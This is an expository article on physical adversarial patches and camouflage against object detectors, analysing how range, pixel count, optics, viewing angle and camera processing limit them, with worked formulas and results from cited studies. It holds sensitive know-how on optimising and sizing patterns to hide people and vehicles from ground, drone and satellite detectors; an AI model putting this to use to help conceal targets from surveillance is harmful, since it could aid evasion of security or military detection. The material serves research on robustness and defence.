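# Viewing geometry, range and resolution limits on physical adversarial patterns

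## How a painted pattern reaches an image detector

A physical adversarial pattern is a printed or painted design, placed on or near an object, that is optimised to make an image-recognition model miss or mislabel the object. A patch is confined to one bounded, usually flat area, such as a sheet of vinyl on a car roof, while full-coverage camouflage covers most of the object's visible surface. Both work because a carefully chosen change to an image can alter a neural network's output even when a much larger random change would not.

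Researchers have put adversarial patterns on cardboard, spectacle frames, T-shirts, road signs and vehicles. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, point out that most of this work concerns cameras on the ground. A camera on an aircraft or a satellite is harder to prepare for because it records the object with fewer pixels and through more air, and the pattern's maker seldom knows where the camera will be.

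### What a detector outputs

An image classifier returns a label for a picture. An object detector must also locate things, so it returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) attacks a simple detector, YOLOv2. Its network reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser and makes five predictions for every cell. Each prediction contains the position and size of a box, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and one score per class. The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold.

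The threshold makes the attacker's job easier, because the pattern only has to push a car's score below it, not make the car look like a tree or empty asphalt. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) shows vehicles that a detector missed because a roof decal lowered their scores from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, just below the required 0.50.

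To find a pattern that does this, Thys and colleagues began with a patch of random pixels and pasted it digitally onto people in photographs. They ran the detector and noted the highest objectness score left in the image. For every pixel of the patch, software can compute whether a slightly higher or lower colour value would reduce that score, and by how much. This set of slopes is the gradient. The optimiser moves the pixels a little in the favourable direction, pastes the patch onto more photographs and repeats, while the detector itself stays unchanged. The quantity it minimises is

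L = L_obj + α·L_nps + β·L_tv

where L_obj is the highest objectness score, L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and L_tv penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The constants α and β set the weight of the two penalties. The last term is there because cameras record such abrupt changes poorly, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, explain.

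Computing the gradient requires access to the inside of the detector, so this is a white-box attack, one that the attacker optimises with full knowledge of the target model. Someone hiding a vehicle from another party's camera will rarely have such knowledge. They would have to optimise the pattern against their own model and rely on transfer, which is a pattern's effect on a model, or in a setting, for which nobody optimised it. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) designed signs against their own classifiers and fooled the sign reader of a production car. But transfer is unreliable. The patches of Thys and colleagues did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a quite different architecture.

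### From the surface to the model

Much of the research on adversarial images deals with digital perturbations, which are changes made to an image after the camera has captured it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that an attacker has to break into the camera system to use them. A physical pattern needs no such access because it is visible on the object, but everything between the surface and the model can alter it before it reaches the model.

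*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the whole path into one expression:

y = h(g(S(A(x, p, τ))))

Here A places the patch p, the only term the attacker controls, in the scene x under physical conditions τ, such as scale, rotation, viewpoint and light. S resizes and normalises the image, g extracts features from it, and h turns the features into boxes, classes and scores.

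The path from pattern to detector starts with the surface and the ink. A printer cannot reproduce the most saturated colours on a screen, and when Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the result was about 46 per cent less colourful than the original. The viewing angle then compresses the pattern in one direction and hides any part that faces away from the camera. Air lowers the contrast by scattering stray light into the line of sight, and turbulence blurs small features. The lens blurs any detail finer than it can resolve. If the camera or the object moves while the shutter is open, detail smears along the direction of travel.

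The sensor combines all the light that lands on one pixel into a single value, so variation within that pixel is lost. Together, the optics and sensor impose a band limit, the finest detail that they pass on to the image. The camera's processor then suppresses noise, along with some of the faint texture that resembles it, and compression discards more fine detail to save space. Resizing to the detector's input format can discard pixels that the camera recorded; Woo and Lee shrink their frames to 256 by 256 before detection. Finally, the detector compares its score with a threshold, so a pattern that lowers the score but leaves it above the threshold does not remove the detection box.

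Most of these steps weaken a pattern, but camera processing can also help the attacker. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, found that it can destroy, introduce or amplify an adversarial pattern. They built images that fooled a classifier when one camera's processor handled them, but did not fool the same classifier when another camera's processor did.

Ground sample distance and nadir angle describe much of the geometry for an overhead camera. Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers, in metres per pixel. Nadir angle is the angle between the camera's line of sight and straight down, so a camera directly above a car views it at zero degrees. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals for a ground sample distance of 0.056 metres, at which a two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide.

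### Counting a success

Attack success rate is the share of objects detected without the pattern that the model misses when the pattern is present. If the model detects no objects without the pattern, Shrestha and colleagues call the rate undefined instead of zero. Definitions of a miss differ. *ColorFD* (2026), an attack on detectors for aerial and satellite images, counts an object as missed when no valid box of its own class remains, so a truck relabelled as a ship would count. For their filmed patches, Woo and Lee instead report the average objectness score with the patch divided by the average without it. A ratio of 0.3 means that the average score fell by 70 per cent, but it does not show how many cars the detector missed.

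A sheet of paper on a car hides part of the car, whatever is printed on it. To separate this effect from that of the design, an experiment needs a control pattern that is the same size but not optimised. Thys and colleagues used a patch of random noise. They took the people the detector found without a patch as the reference, so the no-patch figure is 100 per cent by construction. The detector found 87 per cent of these people with the noise patch and 26 per cent with the best optimised patch. About 13 of the 74 points lost therefore come from having a patch there at all, and 61 from the design.

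That margin is comfortable, but it comes from a test that pasted the patches in digitally. The margin is very thin for the roof decals that Shrestha and colleagues tested in simulated aerial images. Against four detectors, the optimised decals had raw success rates of 2.9 to 6.8 per cent, while an ordinary printed design of the same size had rates of 1.1 to 4.9 per cent. One detector, FCOS, missed 5.3 per cent of vehicles with an optimised decal and 4.9 per cent with the ordinary design. If only the raw rates had been published, readers would have credited the optimisation with an effect that almost any decal produces.

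### The dispute over printed patterns

Early work on adversarial images fed altered files directly into the model. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether the effect survives printing and photographing. They altered photographs to make the image classifier Inception v3 mislabel them, changing each pixel value by at most ε on a scale of 0 to 255. They printed the altered images on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, roughly head-on and in normal indoor light.

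Their measure was the destruction rate: of the images that the alteration had turned from right to wrong, the share that the classifier labelled correctly again after printing and photographing. They compared three ways of computing the alteration. The "fast" method changes every pixel by ε in a single step. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps and arrives at a finer perturbation. The "least likely class" method also takes small steps, towards the label that the classifier rated least probable for the picture. These are the results for ε = 16 on randomly chosen images:

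| Method | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of altered prints | Accuracy on photographs of unaltered prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The method that was nearly perfect on digital files was the weakest after printing, when it lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 11 points, compared with 43 for the crude fast method. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the method's subtle adjustments among exact pixel values, which are not preserved when the print is photographed. Tests that simulated one distortion at a time are consistent with this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast stopped fewer than 5 per cent of the fast and basic iterative images from fooling the classifier, whereas blur, noise and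 JPEG compression stopped up to 80 or 90 per cent of those from the iterative methods.

The experiment showed that adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being photographed, even if they weren't designed for it. It revealed little about the effects of distance or angle, because markers at the corners of each sheet let the software straighten every photograph and restore each picture to its original size and shape. The classifier therefore always received a frontal, full-size view.

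A car approaching a stop sign views it from a continually changing distance and angle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) examined how this affects adversarial patterns in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered photographs of stop signs to defeat a YOLO detector, changing pixel values by up to 51 levels out of 255. They then printed the images on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to represent a full-size sign a few metres away. At 0.5 metres the detector found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs and 29 per cent of those altered by an iterative method. At 1.5 metres the alterations made almost no difference, and the detector found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones.

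Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and otherwise performed alike on altered and unaltered signs. In a small test of viewing angle, it labelled a sign altered by the fast method a "toilet" from one position about 20 centimetres away and a stop sign from the others. They concluded that a car could simply take a majority vote over successive frames, and that the threat to vehicles was small.

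The evidence is thinner than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the unaltered signs too, so an attack could have little measurable effect. One attack even became more effective with distance. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 70 per cent as many signs altered by the fast method to defeat a separate sign classifier as it did unaltered signs, but at 1.5 metres it found only 23 per cent as many. That comparison rests on thirty images, but Lu and colleagues plausibly suggest that these patterns were coarser and so remained visible at a distance where finer ones had blurred away. They also concede that their attack on the detector wasted effort on irrelevant parts of its output. Most important, all their methods fitted a pattern to a single image at a single scale. The study is good evidence that patterns made this way fail when the view changes, but much weaker evidence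 about patterns designed to withstand such changes.

Within months, three of the four researchers who wrote the earlier paper had fooled detectors themselves. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) optimised one stop-sign pattern over frames from twelve videos of a camera approaching real signs. Only large, conspicuous changes to the sign kept working from frame to frame. Two of the three printed versions fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The detector found a bright print of the third, most extreme version in just 1 of 35 frames when it stood in front of trees, but in 22 of 24 frames at close range against open sky. Meanwhile, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues had answered the earlier paper with *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), which describes a method for optimising a pattern over many simulated views at once.

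The stop-sign paper asked whether anyone could construct examples that stay adversarial under many or most viewing conditions. A stop sign is an easy case because an attacker can film the approach along the road beforehand. Someone painting a vehicle against a distant camera has to choose the pattern without knowing the range, angle, weather or lens, so the pattern would have to work across many possible views.

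## Range and the number of pixels on the pattern

The width of an object's image is inversely proportional to the object's distance from the camera. A pattern that is 100 pixels wide at 100 metres is 10 pixels wide at a kilometre. Beyond some range, the image has too few pixels to reproduce the design. Depending on the camera, that range may be ten metres or more than ten kilometres.

### From metres to pixels

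The width of an object in the image, in pixels, is

w = f·W / d

where W is the object's real width, d is the slant range (the straight-line distance from camera to target) and f is the focal length of the lens, converted into pixels. The focal length follows from the number of pixels across the image, N, and the horizontal field of view, θ:

f = (N/2) / tan(θ/2)

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) uses these formulas to calculate the apparent size of military vehicles in footage taken from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away. The width formula, in the simple form given here, assumes that the surface faces the camera squarely, and a tilted surface appears narrower.

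Suppose a vehicle 7 metres long carries a printed panel 2 metres wide and is 5 kilometres from a drone. The drone's wide-angle camera has a field of view of 84 degrees and produces images 1,280 pixels wide, which gives a focal length of 711 pixels. The vehicle spans 711 × 7 / 5,000, or about 1 pixel, and the panel spans about 0.3 pixels. A telephoto camera with a field of view of 1 degree and images 1,920 pixels wide has a focal length of about 110,000 pixels. In its images, the vehicle spans 154 pixels and the panel 44.

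At 5 kilometres, the long lens covers a strip only 87 metres wide, while the wide-angle camera covers 9 kilometres, so the operator must either know roughly where to look or sweep the lens across the area.

A satellite hundreds of kilometres away can record the same panel with far more pixels than the drone's wide-angle camera. The table compares these cases and adds the ground sample distance for which Shrestha and colleagues designed their roof decals.

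| View | Width of scene per pixel | 7 m vehicle | 2 m panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84-degree camera at 5 km | 7.0 m | 1 pixel | 0.3 pixels |
| Satellite image | 0.3 m | 23 pixels | 7 pixels |
| Design case for roof decals | 0.056 m | 125 pixels | 36 pixels |
| 1-degree camera at 5 km | 0.045 m | 154 pixels | 44 pixels |

Whether a pattern will survive depends on the angle it fills and on the camera's angular resolution (the smallest angle at which the camera can separate two details), so distance alone is a poor guide.

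Adding pixels improves angular resolution only up to a limit, because light spreads as it passes through a lens and turns every point into a small disc. Optical engineers usually treat two points as separable if the angle between them is at least 1.22·λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the diameter of the lens. For green light and a 10-centimetre lens, this diffraction limit is 6.7 microradians. A microradian is the angle that one millimetre fills at a distance of one kilometre, so the lens can separate points 3.4 centimetres apart at 5 kilometres. One pixel of the telephoto camera covers 4.5 centimetres at that distance, so a 10-centimetre lens would suit it well. Smaller pixels behind the same lens would mostly record the same blur in more detail.

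At 50 kilometres, this lens cannot separate points less than 34 centimetres apart, so the 2-metre panel is only about six resolvable spots wide, however many pixels the sensor has. From a satellite 500 kilometres up, the limit would be 3.4 metres, and the panel would be smaller than a single spot. Resolving 0.3 metres from that height requires a telescope with an aperture of about 1.1 metres.

### How much of the pattern fits

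A sensor needs at least two pixels per cycle to record a regular pattern correctly, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark stripe. The panel is 44 pixels wide in the telephoto image, so it can carry at most 22 cycles there. It can carry three in the satellite image and none in the wide-angle image. The number of separate colour values falls faster than the number of cycles because it depends on area. The telephoto camera records the panel as about 1,900 pixels and the satellite as about 45. Doubling the range cuts the number of values available for the attacker's design to a quarter.

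Stripes lose contrast before they reach this limit. A pixel averages the light that falls across its width, so at two pixels per cycle it keeps only about 64 per cent of the contrast of smooth stripes, even behind a perfect lens. At one pixel per cycle no contrast remains, because every pixel averages one full cycle of light and dark and records the same grey. Between these two points, the stripes reappear as broader false stripes, an effect called aliasing, like the shimmer on a striped shirt on television. The false pattern may well be visible, but it differs from the one the attacker optimised and changes whenever the camera moves by a fraction of a pixel.

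Shrestha and colleagues turned the sampling limit into a rule for the pattern's designer. They call the pixels of the printed design texels, to keep them apart from the pixels of the camera image. The number of texels that fall across one image pixel is

ρ = R·g / s

where R is the number of texels along one side of the design, g is the ground sample distance in metres per pixel and s is the length of that side in metres. Their decal has 256 texels on a side of 2 metres. At a ground sample distance of 0.056 metres, ρ is 256 × 0.056 / 2, or about 7.2.

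The design file contains 65,536 texels, but the camera records the decal as only about 1,300 pixels. Each pixel therefore averages about 51 texels, roughly a 7 by 7 block. If the texels form a fine black-and-white chequerboard, every pixel comes out almost the same grey. If they have random, unrelated colours, the averaging cuts the variation to about a seventh.

Shrestha and colleagues describe texture finer than two texels per image pixel as lost. Two pixels per cycle is a different measure and is stricter here, because a full cycle must span about 14 texels, or 11 centimetres of roof. During optimisation, they blur the decal by an amount that depends on ρ before placing it on the vehicle, so the optimiser works only with texture that the camera can record.

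A sharper printer allows a larger R, but by the formula this only puts more texels into each pixel. For a given range, the same camera can record more detail only if the attacker makes the pattern physically larger, and the flat part of a roof or bonnet limits its size.

Software can reduce the number of pixels on the pattern after the camera has captured the image. If a detector shrinks a 1,920-pixel frame to 640 pixels, the panel in the telephoto image goes from 44 pixels to 15, as if the vehicle were three times as far away. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) treats the two cases as one problem, because greater distance and digital shrinking both mix neighbouring colours and smooth out fine patterns. An operator can avoid the digital loss by cutting the frame into tiles and running the detector on each at full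 size, but the attacker will rarely know which method is in use.

### Finding the target and carrying the pattern

An adversarial pattern is useful only at ranges where the detector would otherwise find the target. The loss of detail at longer ranges therefore matters only if the pattern stops working while the detector can still find the target, which leaves a band of ranges where the target is unprotected.

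The US Army engineer John Johnson published the Johnson criteria, the traditional standard for finding targets, in 1958 after testing human observers with image-intensifying equipment. He expressed the required image quality as the number of cycles the equipment could resolve across the target's smallest dimension. For a 50 per cent chance of success, observers needed about 1 cycle to detect an object, 4 to recognise its general kind, such as a tank, and 6.4 to identify the model. At two pixels per cycle, this is about 2, 8 and 13 pixels. A 2-metre panel on a vehicle about 2 metres wide would be only 2 pixels across at the detection limit, enough for four blocks of colour.

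Johnson's figures are for trained human observers, and neural networks may need more pixels. In *From Pixels to Planes*, Ciolino and Maddox (2024) tested how coarse satellite images can be before a detector stops working on aircraft. They used 8,123 images with 46,459 labelled aircraft of 120 types, increased the ground sample distance in steps from 0.3 to 2.4 metres, and trained a YOLOv8 detector at each step. They concluded that most aircraft, especially those with wingspans below 20 metres, require a resolution of 0.86 metres per pixel or finer. At 0.86 metres per pixel, an aircraft with a 15-metre wingspan is about 17 pixels wide, and a 2-metre panel on its wing is just over 2 pixels wide.

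That threshold is probably too strict for an attacker who only wants to know when the detector stops finding the aircraft. Ciolino and Maddox scored the detector by mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and whether it assigns the right class. The classes were 120 aircraft types, and wrong types were a main source of the added errors at coarse resolution. A detector that only had to find "an aircraft" could probably manage with fewer pixels. The next coarser resolution tested was 1.2 metres, so the real threshold could also lie anywhere between that and the reported value. The reduction method also kept some pixels and discarded their neighbours, whereas a real sensor would average the light.

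Background also matters a great deal. In *Evaluation of the required optical resolution for deep learning-based long-range UAV detection* (2024), Ojdanić, Paternoster and colleagues at the Vienna University of Technology filmed a drone 289 millimetres wide through a telescope with a 102-millimetre opening, at distances from about 500 to 2,500 metres. At each distance they also filmed a chart of black and white bars and noted the narrowest bars that were still distinguishable. They then ran a Faster R-CNN detector they had trained on about 14,000 drone images.

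Against a clear background, mean average precision stayed above 90 per cent out to 2,222 metres, where the narrowest visible bar was 38 millimetres wide. Against a complex background, it stayed above 90 per cent only out to 1,167 metres, where the narrowest visible bar was 9.3 millimetres wide. The drone therefore had to span 7.5 bars against the clear background and 31 against the complex one. Two bars make a cycle, so these figures correspond to about 4 and 16 cycles, well above Johnson's single cycle for detection.

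A pattern's pixel count is an upper limit on the detail the camera records. Given the telescope's focal length and pixel size, the drone must have spanned nearly 90 pixels at 1,167 metres, but only 31 distinguishable bars would have fitted across it. At 2,222 metres it spanned about 46 pixels, and fewer than 8 bars would have fitted. The air and the optics had blurred most of the detail that the pixels could have recorded.

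None of these experiments involved adversarial patterns, but they show how the comparison depends on the scene. A panel two-sevenths the length of a vehicle receives two-sevenths of the pixels across it. Against a plain background, a detector needs about 8 bars across the vehicle, so the panel has about two at the detection limit. Against clutter, the detector needs 31, so the panel has about nine. A patch is therefore more likely to remain effective out to the target's detection limit in a busy street or a wood than on open sand or snow.

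### Coarse patterns and faint targets

An attacker can compensate for the loss of detail by painting large blocks, which remain visible at long range, instead of fine texture. The attacker also benefits because a distant target already has a low detection score, so even a weakened pattern may push it below the threshold.

Experiments with digital perturbations partly support using coarse patterns. Researchers call fine detail high-frequency, because it has many cycles across the width of the image, and call broad shapes and gradients low-frequency. Some early studies attributed the weakness of neural networks to high frequencies, but others attacked networks successfully with low ones. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work as showing that vision networks rely strongly on coarse features but can still fail when fine ones change.

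Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, split attacked images into frequency bands and measured how far each band differed from the original. The largest changes were in the finer parts of the coarse bands, rather than in the coarsest or finest detail. An attack that combined these bands with the coarsest one fooled image classifiers 99 per cent of the time on average.

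However, a pattern that is coarse in a whole photograph may be too fine for a distant vehicle. One of the bands with the largest changes in that experiment contains cycles roughly 8 to 16 pixels long. The panel in the satellite image is 7 pixels wide, so it cannot hold even one such cycle. The whole vehicle is 23 pixels wide and could hold one to three. This favours full-coverage camouflage over patches at long range. Successful low-frequency attacks on large, close pictures also do not establish that a few blocks of colour on a car roof would have the same effect.

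Work on printed patches applies the same idea more directly. *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) describes a patch that relies more on low frequencies, on the grounds that these lose less when the image shrinks. Bagley and colleagues instead build their patches from superpixels, irregular blocks of a single colour. At each optimisation step, they group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into blocks, then compute how altering the pixels would change the blocks' borders and colours, and in turn the detector's score. Superpixels keep hard edges between large areas, whereas the usual penalty on abrupt changes produces soft gradients.

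Bagley and colleagues tested the patches physically by displaying them on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures. The screen let them vary the patches' size and position without reprinting. They report that the patches outperformed earlier designs both digitally and on the screen. They also found that more superpixels generally make an attack more effective but less robust. Using fewer, larger blocks therefore increases an attack's range but loses some strength up close.

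A patch that looks smooth and natural can still contain fine detail. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the frequencies in several kinds of patch and found little difference in fine detail between those that resemble ordinary pictures and those that look like coloured noise.

*FCA* (2021) gives some support to the argument about faint targets. It tests full-coverage camouflage on a car at six camera distances and from all sides. Against a YOLOv5 detector, the attack success rate was 100 per cent in most cases at the two shortest distances, 1.5 and 3. It fell at middle distances, was lowest around 10, and returned to 100 per cent in most cases at the longest distance, 20. One would expect this curve if the camouflage weakens with distance while the car itself becomes harder to detect.

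But the same curve could arise if almost any unusual paint hid a car that was only just detectable. This effect can be large. In Shrestha and colleagues' work on roof decals, an ordinary design achieved nearly as much as an optimised one. Attributing success at long range to the optimisation therefore requires repeating the size-matched control at every distance. The attacker's gain is also limited when a vehicle's score is only just above the threshold, because a slightly greater distance would hide it without any pattern.

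### Tests at ground level

Few direct measurements of range exist. According to *AdvScene* (2026), most studies report results at a few separate distances or viewpoints rather than continuously through a scene. The distances are also short, because most of these patches are meant for people to wear or hold near a camera.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, printed three patches, each 30 centimetres square, on T-shirts and photographed the wearers in four indoor and outdoor settings. For each patch, they collected 100 images in each of three distance ranges and ran the YOLOv2 detector on them. At 2 to 4 metres, the best patch had an attack success rate of 53 per cent and another reached 44 per cent. The rates fell at 5 to 7 metres, and at 8 to 10 metres none of the patches had any effect.

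This failure occurred even though Tan and colleagues had prepared for distance by blurring the patch more heavily during optimisation when the person in the training image was smaller. They attribute the failure to the patch becoming small and blurred in the image, and suggest larger patches as one remedy.

A 30-centimetre patch spans roughly 33 pixels at 3 metres and 11 at 9 metres, assuming a phone camera with a 65-degree field of view and a detector input 416 pixels wide, both common values. At 9 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall is still about 62 pixels high, which is ample for detection. That distance is in the band described earlier, where the detector still finds the target but the pattern no longer works.

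If 11 pixels were also too few for a 2-metre panel on a vehicle, the panel would stop working beyond about 130 metres from the wide-angle drone camera. The vehicle would still be about 38 pixels long there, and would shrink to 20 pixels only at 250 metres. With the telephoto camera, the panel would span more than 11 pixels out to about 20 kilometres, but blur from the lens and the air would end its effect sooner. These figures assume that the detector receives the images at full size. They also rest on one set of T-shirt patches and one old detector, so they give only a rough idea of the range at which a pattern stops working.

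Zheng and colleagues saw the same trend with a larger collection of patches. They photographed 30 types of patch in 540 frames, using a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from many angles. They report that the average precision for people, which is higher when the attack is weaker, rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance increased "from 0m to 9m", although the shortest distance they tested was 3 metres. The experiment compared defences, programs that look for a patch and remove or blot it out before detection, so part of the rise may come from defences that work better at longer range, and not only from weaker patches.

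Over very short distances, the trend can reverse. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested a patch 24 centimetres square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The attack was stronger at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5. They interpret this as robustness to distance and describe 1.5 metres as representative of far-range surveillance. But the result may only show that half a metre is unusually close. A camera at that distance may record only part of the person, and a patch optimised on ordinary photographs of pedestrians has not been fitted to that view.

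Converting these distances to angles makes them comparable with an attack on a vehicle. A milliradian is the angle that one millimetre spans at one metre, so a 24-centimetre patch at 1.5 metres spans 160 milliradians. A 2-metre panel spans the same angle at 12.5 metres.

| Pattern and distance | Angle filled | A 2 m panel fills this angle at |
|---|---|---|
| 24 cm patch of Yan and colleagues at 0.5 m | 480 milliradians | 4 m |
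| The same patch at 1.5 m | 160 milliradians | 12.5 m |
| 30 cm patch of Tan and colleagues at 2–4 m | 75–150 milliradians | 13–27 m |
| The same patch at 8–10 m | 30–38 milliradians | 53–67 m |
| 2 m vehicle panel at 5 km | 0.4 milliradians | 5,000 m |

The "far" test of Yan and colleagues is thus equivalent to photographing a vehicle panel from across a street. At 5 kilometres the panel fills an angle 400 times smaller. A long lens can make up for the lost pixels, as the telephoto example shows, but a test with a phone at 1.5 metres doesn't measure the effects of that lens, vibration or kilometres of air.

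### An overlay that distance does not weaken

An experiment by van Lier and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, appears to contradict everything above. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on footage of nine military and civilian vehicles driving in circles at known distances from the cameras, then optimised a faint pattern to stop the detector from detecting anything. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255, too little for an untrained viewer to notice easily. They optimised it only on footage from 1,500 metres and applied it at seven other ranges.

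| Range | Mean average precision without the pattern | With the pattern | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The paper's abstract gives a median reduction in the score of more than 95 per cent, but the values in the table have a median and a mean of about 90 per cent. The reduction comes from the pattern's design, since random noise of the same strength reduced the score by less than 1 per cent on average, and a shuffled version of the pattern reduced it by 16 per cent.

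These results come from a mid-wave infrared camera in daylight. In visible light, van Lier and colleagues found that a pattern optimised on two of the vehicles reduced the score on the other seven by an average of 75 per cent. The pattern's effect also depended heavily on the camera, as the visible-light version reduced the score by only 7 per cent on the daytime infrared footage.

Distance made little difference because Van Lier and colleagues added the pattern to the whole frame after the camera had recorded it. In the terms used here, it is a digital perturbation. The pattern has a separate value for every pixel in the frame, whatever the range. When a vehicle moves from 1,500 to 4,500 metres, its image shrinks to a third of its original width, but the pattern stays the same size. A pattern painted on the vehicle would shrink with it and lose eight-ninths of its pixels.

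The experiment helps with the argument about faint targets because it weakens the target and leaves the pattern at full strength. The reductions were largest at 4,000 and 4,500 metres, where the detector performed worst without the pattern. But they did not grow steadily with range, and the complete success at 4,500 metres means little because the score was already only 0.10 without it.

Van Lier and colleagues note that the overlay adds fine detail that camera optics might normally keep out of a recording. They suggest that a defender could look for this detail in the image's frequencies, or notice that the compressed files are larger.

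## Viewing angle and the visible surface

Greater range shrinks every part of a vehicle's image by the same factor, but a change in viewing angle alters the image's proportions. As the angle changes, a flat patch narrows as it tilts away from the camera (foreshortening), patterned faces of the vehicle turn out of view, and unpatterned faces come into view, which gives the detector fresh evidence that a vehicle is there.

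### The pixels on a tilted panel

Take a flat panel of area A on a vehicle's roof and a camera at altitude h above it. If the nadir angle is θ, the slant range is

d = h / cos θ

A panel that faced the camera squarely would cover f²·A / d² pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. The roof panel tilts away by θ, which shrinks its image in one direction by a factor of cos θ. The number of pixels on the panel is therefore

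N = f²·A·cos θ / d² = f²·A·cos³θ / h²

At 60 degrees, cos θ is one half, so the slant range is twice the altitude. Doubling the range leaves a quarter of the pixels, and foreshortening halves that to one eighth. A roof decal that covers 36 by 36 pixels from directly above covers 18 by 9 from this angle, or 162 pixels instead of about 1,300. At two pixels per cycle, it can carry nine full cycles in one direction and four in the other.

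The formula assumes that the aircraft keeps its altitude and turns its camera towards the panel. A drone that circles at a constant slant range loses only one factor of cos θ. A camera fixed to look straight down is a special case because its sensor is parallel to the roof, so an ordinary lens reproduces the panel at the same size anywhere in the frame. The panel still fills a smaller angle near the edge of the frame, so atmospheric blur removes more of its detail there.

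An upright panel on the vehicle's side behaves differently. If the camera is on that side and square to it, cos θ gives way to sin θ for the tilt:

N = f²·A·sin θ·cos²θ / h²

The table compares two panels of equal size, with the roof panel seen from directly above as 100 per cent. The other panel's figure is zero from directly above, reaches its maximum at about 35 degrees and exceeds the roof panel's figure beyond 45 degrees.

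| Nadir angle | Slant range | Roof panel | Side panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 h | 100% | 0% |
| 30° | 1.2 h | 65% | 38% |
| 45° | 1.4 h | 35% | 35% |
| 60° | 2.0 h | 12.5% | 22% |
| 75° | 3.9 h | 2% | 6% |

The share of the vehicle's image that the pattern fills also changes with viewing angle. A car can be approximated as a box 4.5 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high, with a pattern covering the top and ordinary paint elsewhere. From directly above, the pattern fills the car's entire image. At 60 degrees from nadir, with the car side-on, it fills only 41 per cent, and the rest shows doors, windows and wheels. In the simulated aerial images of Shrestha and colleagues, attack success fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of nadir to zero beyond 60 degrees, although their object detectors showed no clear trend with angle.

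### Tilting a printed patch

The cleanest test of foreshortening is to rotate the patch while keeping the object fixed. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) did this indoors in *Breaking the Illusion*, using a webcam, patches printed on ordinary paper, and a fixed scene that included a cup, a bottle, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. One patch, about a quarter of the image wide, was designed to suppress all YOLOv3 detections from anywhere in the scene. Smaller patches, 7 or 11 centimetres square, each overlapped a single object and targeted YOLOv5.

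The large patch kept its effect when tilted away from the camera by up to about 40 degrees, at which point it still had 77 per cent of its frontal width. The small patches held up reasonably well to about 30 degrees. These are YOLOv5's confidence scores for the objects as the patch turned about one of the two tilting axes, with both directions shown:

| Object | No patch | Patch facing camera | Tilted 30° | Tilted 60° |
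|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a person | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Cup | 0.78 | 0 | 0.14 / 0 | 0.66 / 0.14 |
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.59 / 0.64 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.85 |

At 60 degrees a patch appears half as wide as it does from the front, and most of the scores had nearly recovered. The cup was an exception in one direction. Foreshortening is the same in both directions, so the difference probably comes from the lighting or from which part of the cup the patch covered.

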